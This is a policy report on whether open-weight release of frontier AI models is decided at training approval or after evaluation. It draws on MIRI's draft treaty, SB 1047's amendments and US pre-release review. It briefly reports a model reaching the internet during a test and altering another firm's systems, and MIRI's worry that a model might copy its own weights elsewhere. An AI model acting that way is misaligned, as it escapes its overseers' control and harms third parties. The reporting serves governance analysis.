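# Open-weight release of frontier AI models: deciding at training approval or after evaluation

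## Open weights, training approval and the two points of decision

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to a request. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. In most of the world, the developer alone decides whether to publish the weights. Some proposals for international control of AI would change this by requiring developers to get permission before a large training run. The body that gave permission would also have to decide whether the developer may publish the resulting model's weights. It could decide at training approval, before the model exists, or after the finished model has been tested.

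No international body approves training runs today, although a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, would create one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, described AI risk management as largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write parts of it into law.

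Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the closed frontier. It places the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, about six months behind, and ranks Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 first overall. The gap depends heavily on the task. In the results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on a public coding test, against 75.2 for Fable 5.2, but only 13.1 on Amazon's own test of very long tasks, against 72.6 for Fable 5.2.

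### What a downloader gets

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output misses the target, repeating this over an enormous body of text, code and images. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Training produces a file containing these weights. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Kimi K3, the model on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (in practice, weights). At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

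A customer of a closed model never receives the weights. The customer sends requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return its answers. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Release* that the host can monitor requests, limit their number and block a user at any time. It can also replace the model without notice, which frustrates customers who have built products on the old version. Someone who runs downloaded weights has a version that stays the same and can keep sensitive data in-house, but no host monitors how they use the model.

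Anyone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it without restriction. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A hospital could adapt a model to its own patient records without sending them to anyone, and a criminal group could train it to stop refusing requests. Developers of closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning too, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer then mediates or oversees the changes.

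Someone who has a model's weights still needs the hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, needed at least eight data-centre chips, at an upfront cost of some $200,000 before servers. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters. Renting machines lowers the upfront cost, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some smaller open-weight models run on a personal device. But for the largest models, it is mostly companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals that can do serious work on the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, accept this but add that one capable team can remove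 a model's safeguards and put the altered version online for everybody else.

People often call such models "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires developers to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the required information about training data.

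That missing information matters a lot to a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but less to a regulator worried about misuse, because a person with only the weights can already run the model and change it. Licences offer limited protection against misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this. The important decision for an approving body is therefore about the weights, whatever licence terms the developer attaches to them.

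### What a reviewer can know, and when

A developer first plans the model, choosing the size of the network, the data, the amount of computing power and the model's purpose, and reserves the chips. Training approval would come at this stage, before the expensive training run starts.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the network works through its training data, typically by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Most of its general knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting base model can continue a passage convincingly but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, the developer makes the model usable through examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. This is also when developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer, and sometimes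 outsiders, then evaluate the model by testing what it can do and how it behaves, ideally also after someone has tried to modify it. The last step is release, which can mean a product on the developer's servers, a download, or one followed by the other. In practice the order is less strict, since developers also test unfinished versions and go back to post-train the same base model more than once.

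At training approval, a reviewer would have the training plan and the developer's record. The plan would include the amount of computing power, which an inspector could compare with the chips in the building, as well as the training data and what the developer will filter out of it. The reviewer would also know which company is applying, how well it protects its servers, and what it says the model is for. More computing power generally yields a more capable model, so the reviewer could make a rough forecast of the model's capabilities.

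They do not show which dangerous capabilities the model will have. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from computing power used while the model is answering, rather than from larger models alone. Moonshot, for example, explained on its Kimi site that it made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving the existing K3 much more post-training, and on the company's own test of long coding tasks the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent. A regulator that had approved K3's original training run could not have predicted that gain from the application. It would also have had to decide whether permission for the first run covered the second round of training or whether Moonshot had to apply again.

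Nobody knows at training approval what conditions will be at release, either. Much of the argument over open weights is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model that would be the most dangerous one available for download in January may add little risk by December if three competitors have released similar models in the meantime. Defences may or may not have improved by then.

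All of this favours waiting, but a developer must decide before training whether to filter hazardous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Tse and colleagues agree that it is among the most durable defences, though they caution that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies later. A company that expects to keep its model closed can rely instead on monitoring and on blocking abusive customers, but if it later decides to release the weights, it cannot add filtering without training again. An approving body therefore has to consider the best-supported protection for an open release before it has the evidence about the model's dangers.

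Evaluation does not settle every question either. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. Still, a reviewer with test results knows far more than one with only a plan.

### Five rules and one training run

A hypothetical developer, Northmere, applies in January to train a software engineering model on 40,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, the run will take roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The training data are public text and code, with detailed virology left out. Northmere wants to publish the weights in December because it makes money by installing and maintaining models for other firms.

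Northmere finishes training in September and evaluators report in October. Suppose there are two possible findings. The bad one is that, after a week of fine-tuning, a copy of the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help, which no downloadable model can yet do. The clean one is that even a fine-tuned copy adds nothing to the harm people can do with models already online.

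Under a withholding commitment, Northmere signs a binding promise in January not to publish the weights, and receives permission to train in return. The weights then stay on Northmere's servers whatever the October finding is. If the finding is bad, no one has to persuade the company to abandon a launch it has spent most of a year preparing. If it is clean, firms that wanted to run the model on their own machines still have to rent access or use something else. Northmere might later train a smaller model on this one's answers, or produce an improved version as Moonshot did with K3, so the commitment has a gap unless it covers those models too. It also needs an end date if it is meant to lapse.

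Northmere could instead promise, before training, to publish the weights. A government that had paid for the run might insist on this, or Northmere might offer it to win customers who dislike depending on a single supplier. If the evaluation finds no serious danger, the promise gives outsiders a firm date to plan around. If it finds that the model is a working intrusion tool, Northmere has to break its promise or release the tool to anyone with the hardware to run it. Moonshot publicly promised in October 2026 to release the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, and it met the date. It was taking a much smaller risk than Northmere would, because its model was already finished and could be tested. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, on the day of the announcement, that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's servers.

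Under two-stage approval, Northmere must declare in January that it plans to release open weights in December. The body reviews the application with that plan in mind, and before it lets training begin, it might require stricter filtering or tests on fine-tuned copies. Permission to train does not include permission to release the weights, so in October the body reviews the evaluation results and either confirms the plan or refuses it. After a refusal, Northmere can still sell access to the model. A developer that declared a closed model but decided in the autumn to release the weights would need a new decision, perhaps with further tests, because the body approved the training on the understanding that the model would stay closed.

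With deferral, the January permission contains no release plan, and the choice between open and closed weights is made only after the evaluators have reported. The outcome in October may be the same as under two-stage approval, with Northmere publishing the weights after a clean finding and withholding them after a bad one. But in the months before, nobody has asked whether the data plan is good enough for an open release, and the evaluators may have designed their tests for a model that runs only on a company's servers. The rule must also specify whether the body or Northmere decides in October, once the results are in, and what happens if the tests run late. If the weights stay closed until somebody gives permission, a delay costs Northmere money, but if Northmere may publish once a deadline passes, it has little reason to help the evaluators finish.

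A refusal under deferral need not be final. Tse and colleagues write that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are open. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, citing fears of spam and offensive output among other reasons, and published the weights nine months later, as RedMonk recounts. The body in the invented case could likewise refuse in October and reconsider the following summer, when defenders have had time to repair the weaknesses that the model exploits.

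The remaining option is to have no control on release. The body approves the training run, checks the chips and perhaps the security of the building, and leaves publication to the company. Northmere could put the weights online in September, before the evaluators have started, and if they found a problem in October, the weights would already be public. Under this rule, any caution has to come from the developer. Z.AI was cautious with GLM-5.3, one of the stronger Chinese open-weight models of 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then gave broader access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. With no control on release, a competitor with the same model could have published the weights without taking any of the earlier steps.

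## The case for deciding before training

A body that decides on open-weight release before training knows less than one that decides after evaluation, so the case for deciding early has to rest on what could go wrong between those two points.

The body can reverse a refusal but not a publication. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that no government could stop people using powerful models whose weights are already public, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This irreversibility favours a promise in January over a decision in October only if the October review is likely to fail, because a refusal in October would keep the weights private just as well.

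One way it could fail is for the evaluators to pass a dangerous model. MIRI wrote in *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a letter to the office of Senator Mitt Romney, that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, and that there is no good scientific measure of whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do. To test for misuse, experts pick the most dangerous actions they can think of and see whether the model, or a novice using it, can carry them out. Testing what a model might do on its own initiative is much harder, because evaluators would need to establish its full range of abilities. A published model also keeps improving after the test. Scher and colleagues mention that somebody could discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it far better at some critical task. People who download the weights have years to find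 such methods, rather than the few weeks that Northmere's evaluators have.

This is a good reason to distrust a clean result, but it is also a problem for supporters of an early decision, because the reviewer in January knows even less. The argument works only if a model stays closed by default when neither review can show that it is safe to publish. Someone who expects most models to be harmless has little reason to accept that default.

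Someone could also steal the weights before the reviewers decide whether to release them. The weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, if not earlier, and MIRI's letter warns that specialised security can be expensive and slow to build. The institute wants strict standards well in advance, partly in case a future model copies its own weights to a less secure place. A company that expects to publish the weights soon after training has little reason to spend money defending them from a foreign intelligence service in the meantime. If the evaluation then counts against release, the company has to protect for years weights that it has guarded poorly for weeks. A company that commits before training to withholding the weights knows from the start what security it must build. But the body could demand strong security from every applicant, whatever each plans to do with the weights,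 so this argument supports early security more than an early decision on release.

The remaining argument is that the body has more bargaining power before training. In January, Northmere needs its permission and has spent little. By October, Northmere has trained the model and may have customers and investors waiting. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, at about $500,000 in 2025. If Northmere's 40,000 chips are comparable, they cost about $1.25 billion. Refusing open release would not wipe out that investment, because the chips have other uses and Northmere can still sell access to the model. Still, a regulator finds it easier to refuse a plan than a finished product. The argument's weakness is that a body too timid to refuse in October might also be too timid to enforce Northmere's January promises.

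### A treaty that stops earlier

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would put the decision earlier than any withholding commitment, because it governs whether a model may be trained at all. A coalition led by the United States and China would measure each training run by the total number of operations, or calculations, that its chips perform. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need no permission, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval. The treaty would prohibit larger runs, though its technical body could grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

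A developer in the middle band must report the run before it starts and open its training code and data to the technical body. On-site inspectors from both countries must then approve the run in writing, and either country can refuse or require changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. Northmere's run would not qualify for this procedure because, at 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it is 140 times the threshold above which training is banned.

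Scher and colleagues argue that the world must stop "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, inspectors have to police its use as well as the training of new models. Their draft would let inspectors check that chips are not training a new model, which they consider much easier than checking what an existing model is doing. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but capabilities can't yet be forecast reliably, so they limit the number of computing operations instead and set that limit low to leave a margin for error.

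Several open-weight models are already over that limit. The draft estimates about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for DeepSeek-R1, both Chinese, and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models, open and closed, had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Since the coalition cannot withdraw the open ones, the draft bans further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That would prevent a major upgrade, but it would do little to stop people from removing safeguards. MIRI's own letter describes undoing safety training as quick and cheap, and the draft leaves any training under 10<sup>22</sup> operations unsupervised.

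The articles contain no rule on publishing the weights of new models below the ban. The technical body may test a permitted model after training, but the results are used to decide whether the thresholds need revising, and a developer does not need to pass the tests before release. The article on research forbids sharing prohibited research but does not cover sharing the weights of an approved model. The closest thing to a release policy is in an appendix of steps that governments could take now. It suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and evaluation to address risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Summary*, a May 2026 abridgement, covers all fifteen articles and adds no rule on release.

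The draft combines a ban on large runs with no control on release for smaller ones. This is reasonable as long as every permitted model is harmless, but the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in two years would match one of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> today, which is more than any of the three open models above used. The draft restricts research to slow this trend and allows the technical body to change the thresholds, but lowering a threshold would not recall weights already published under the old one.

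The treaty's chip rules would help a little. Any cluster with more computing capacity or chip memory than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, and Kimi K3's weights take up 5,600 gigabytes at two bytes each, so people could not run it at that precision on an unmonitored cluster. They could run gpt-oss-120B, which needs about 240 gigabytes. Even in the monitored facilities, inspectors would mainly look for forbidden training, so a criminal could well run a published model there unnoticed.

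### What happened to California's bill

A bill that came close to becoming law in California originally required developers to judge a model's safety before training it, but the legislature later dropped that requirement. The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, from February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and others of similar performance. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and account for what others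 might do to the model after training.

Because a planned model could not yet be tested, the bill let the developer clear it by comparison with another model. The planned model had to be one that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a model already cleared or a model the bill did not cover that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Frontier developers are usually trying to beat existing models, so they could seldom have used this route.

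A developer that could not clear its model in advance could still train it if it first had protection against theft, a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession of "a person", a term that included any individual or company. Read literally, that covered the computers of everyone who had downloaded the weights, which no developer can switch off. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that supporters of open models feared only closed models could comply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz maintained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill had never been meant to hold developers responsible for other people's copies.

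Even on the literal reading, the shutdown duty could end, because the developer had to test the model after training and got a second chance to clear it. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's supporters, said developers could open-source any covered model once they had tested it and reasonably ruled out specific, highly hazardous capabilities. If the model failed the tests, the developer had to meet conditions that would be very hard to meet with published weights, such as taking reasonable measures to prevent anyone from turning the model into a derivative that caused critical harm. In effect, the February text kept a frontier model closed by default and let the developer open it after a clean evaluation. The developer itself judged whether the model had passed and certified this to a new state office.

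Senators weakened the first step in April by making it optional. Under the 16 April version of the California Legislature's retitled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the developer "may" make the determination before training, where the earlier version used "shall". The amended bill renamed a favourable result a "limited duty exemption". A developer that exempted its model by an honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. That remedy works for a closed model, but a developer that had already published the weights could stop only its own copy.

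In June, an amendment removed ordinary open releases from the shutdown duty by excluding models that people had received under a general licence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, then proposed to abolish the exemption. Developers would set up safety procedures before training and assess the model's risks afterwards, before using or releasing it. The committee told the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch" and denied that the bill created a licensing regime.

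The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer". Before training, developers still had to protect against theft and write a testing plan that included how the tests would deal with later modifications by others. The decision on release came last, and a developer could not make a model publicly available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a limited form of the marginal-risk test. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to Tech Policy Press's legislation tracker (2024).

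Over seven months, the judgement about danger before training went from compulsory to optional and was then dropped, while all of these drafts kept the duty to secure the weights before training. The reasons were partly political. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, credits the August changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* attributes some of the opposition that the legislators accommodated to misconceptions. The amendments are therefore better evidence of what could pass than of what is safe. But the original determination also had a defect that political support could not have fixed, because it required developers to make a kind of forecast that MIRI believes nobody can make.

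### Licences that settle the terms in advance

A licensing system could fix release terms without the legislature having to judge each model. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a United States agency and three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which Northmere exceeds by a factor of fourteen. Data centres would need a compute licence above 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, roughly a hundred H100s. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and have to declare the application's purpose.

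An applicant for the training licence would have to submit plans for managing the risks of both development and deployment, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. ControlAI does not mention open weights, but its scheme would be hard to apply to them. If the regulator ordered a shutdown, Northmere could not shut down other people's copies. The scheme would also rely on application developers coming forward for licences, and somebody who has downloaded the weights can build an application without telling anyone. A developer that intended to publish the weights would struggle to write an acceptable plan, so the training licence might commit it to a closed model even without a rule about open weights.

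Avin's *AI Regulation* is a flow chart for national regulation of advanced civilian models that covers open release. Under it, a developer needs permission to train a high-risk model, and training a very high-risk one is a crime. A developer with permission first trains a minimal version and then larger ones, submitting each for outside testing. If outside testers and the public find that the benefits outweigh the risks, the developer designs a controlled form of access, such as a monitored connection to its servers. It then has the model to itself for an "exclusivity period" of some years. Afterwards, an independent auditor reassesses the model, considering experience with it and changes in the world. If the auditor finds no danger, the developer or somebody else releases the model as open source. Otherwise, a national body or an international consortium takes it over.

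Avin modelled the exclusivity period on drug patents, which let other firms sell generic versions once they expire. Everyone knows before training that the model will start closed and that an audit will follow, so the developer can plan its security and prices around a protected period. The public can expect the weights to be released eventually unless the audit goes badly. The difficulty is setting the length of the period, which Avin leaves to the competition authority and a risk regulator. Raschka estimates that the leading open-weight model is currently about three months behind the closed frontier, so a model released after several years of exclusivity might be very safe but of little use to anyone. If foreign developers publish comparable models in the meantime, the period will have protected the licence holder's income more than the public.

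### When the model turns out to be harmless

The main objection to a blanket withholding commitment is that it withholds harmless models along with dangerous ones. If Northmere's October finding is clean, its customers lose the download and nobody is safer. The more often evaluations come back clean, the more often this happens. In a 2025 analysis of a later frontier AI bill, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that measures adopted early on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

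Supporters of early commitments reply that the body can release Northmere from its promise in October or the following year. The February version of SB 1047 worked roughly this way, since testing after training could free a model from the duties that kept it closed. Avin's audit would do the same after a longer wait.

This is a good answer to the charge that the loss is permanent, but it weakens some of the original case. If the body lifts the promise whenever the tests find no problems, it relies on the same imperfect tests as under deferral, and Northmere will press just as hard for a quick decision. The promise still keeps the weights closed if the body does nothing, and Northmere has still had to build its security and its business around a closed model from the start. To preserve more of the original case, the body would have to write the conditions for lifting the promise into the January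 permission, including the earliest date and the tests that fine-tuned copies must pass.

The permission would also have to require filtered training data, even from a developer that expects to keep its model closed. Otherwise the body might be unable to safely release the developer from a promise to keep the weights closed.

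## The case for deciding after evaluation

A body that decides after evaluation has the test results as well as everything it knew at training approval, so it has a better chance of refusing release of a dangerous model without also holding back a harmless one.

Waiting also helps the body judge marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, said this risk should be judged by whether it is greater than the risk from a closed model, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights that are already online. A reviewer in January can make a rough guess at the first two comparisons, but hardly at the last. The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one.

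Supporters of deferral also expect most models to pass evaluation. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and Özcan and colleagues think open access may remain appropriate for most systems. They knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by then. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an approving body would review only the largest training runs. Even among the ten most downloaded models, some were about 400 times larger than others, and a good record for small models is little evidence of how the next frontier model will behave. Özcan and colleagues also warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe as proof of safety.

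A test after training can apply to open and closed models alike. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, an outside tester's setup error let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting it skip tests that 1.1 had to go through. Without a common test, companies apply their own standards. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for helping people make weapons, while DeepSeek let anyone download R1, which Özcan and colleagues note scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks.

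Evaluators can't test open and closed models under quite the same conditions, though. MacCarthy accepts that people can strip some open models of their safeguards in minutes, but argues that they can also get round the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. Distillation means training another model on the first one's answers. The developer of a closed model, however, has a chance to notice and cut those customers off. A fair common test would measure what each model can do in the form people will get. For open weights, that means testing a copy after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards and retrain it.

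### Amodei's statement

On 27 July 2026, Anthropic, which sells closed models, published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for basing the decision on test results. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

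His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. That danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue things their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights are potentially riskier in these cases, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

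Amodei instead wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals to test the most capable models from any country while exempting weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. He argues that whether open models add risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

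He applies this to the letter's claims as well. The signatories said that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if governments moved as fast as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. He wants rigorous testing before release to answer such questions, but testing can answer only part of this one. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps someone make a virus, but whether vaccine makers could keep up depends on factories, regulators and hospitals, which no test of the model covers.

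Amodei also said that testing must be global to be effective, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is in China's interest too. If the United States tested only American models, an attacker could still download an untested Chinese one. Deciding after evaluation therefore makes more sense as a rule for an international body than for one country acting alone.

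The statement is a reply to a proposed ban and doesn't discuss training approval. It also doesn't specify who would run the tests or what result should keep weights private. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since free open-weight models compete with its products. But its proposal would put its own models through the same tests, which a ban on open weights would not have done.

### From staged release to tiers

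Deferring the decision leaves room for options between full publication and none. While OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, it published three smaller versions one after another, starting in February, and chose the steps and intervals itself. According to the NTIA, staged release is meant to allow time for safety research and for risks to appear at one stage before access widens.

In its 2024 report, which President Biden had ordered, the agency recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for signs of danger but not restrict them for the time being. It acknowledged that if the government relied on monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models. Testing before release can provide some of that evidence sooner. OpenAI did this voluntarily in 2025 with gpt-oss, an open-weight language model. It said it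 would test the model against its own safety framework, delayed the launch in July over safety concerns, and published the weights in August after studying copies it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels would turn this practice into a common scheme in which a model becomes more widely available the safer it has proved. Most models would stay open to everybody. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, its developer could offer the download only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank does with health data. A more cautious developer could provide a sandbox, where researchers work with the model without receiving the weights. A model that would be unsafe even under the strictest of these arrangements should not be released.

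Several bodies would share the work of assigning models to these tiers. Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would set the risk thresholds and testing methods. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure would help define the threats. Developers would assess their models against those standards before release, and governments would handle enforcement. Özcan and colleagues recommend testing models against specific threat scenarios and preparing a "safety case", a structured argument that ties each precise claim about a model's safety to the evidence for it. They suggest that safety institutes might work with intelligence agencies and use classified data to design the tests, so some of the evidence could be secret.

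Tiered access would help most when the findings are mixed. Suppose evaluators found in October that Northmere's model could not break into networks on its own but made skilled intruders much faster. The body could let universities that study network defence download the model, while everybody else used it through Northmere's monitored servers. If the body could choose only between open and closed, and chose closed, those universities could not examine the model's weights.

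The scheme doesn't set figures for the thresholds or assign anyone to overrule a developer that puts its own model in too open a tier. An approving body could do that job. Verified downloads also depend on every recipient keeping the file private. The weights of LLaMA, an early language model, leaked online soon after Meta gave them to approved researchers in 2023.

### How the United States reviews models before release

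Since June 2026, the United States has been building a pre-release review of AI models that largely leaves out open weights. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, called for a framework under which developers voluntarily show advanced models to the government. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so it does not formally give anyone the power to stop a release.

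The White House completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. People briefed on its contents told the news site Axios that it covers only closed models (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It also states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out that this seems to exclude the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese open-weight ones. Officials told AI executives on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

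The government has stopped releases anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended public access to them. The department acted because another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and did not base the order on a systematic evaluation, according to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a framework backed by such threats is voluntary in name only.

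The government eventually lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. The controls had worked because Anthropic could switch off access on its own servers. If the company had published the weights in the spring, the department could have ordered it to stop distributing them, but people would have kept their copies. So a government that reviews closed models before open ones is starting with the models for which a mistake is easier to correct.

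The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, works under separate voluntary agreements. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, counts five, each with a frontier developer. The agreements cover an open-weight model only if one of those developers chooses to submit it. CAISI cannot block a release, and Sexton notes that a developer can withdraw at any time. The memo also describes CAISI's $15 million budget as too small for systematic testing and recommends at least $100 million a year.

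The oversight added in the autumn also included no power to block a release. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. None of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list treats open weights separately, and an auditor who objected to a planned release could only tell the board.

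Congress could go further. In early December it had three serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before the release of any advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

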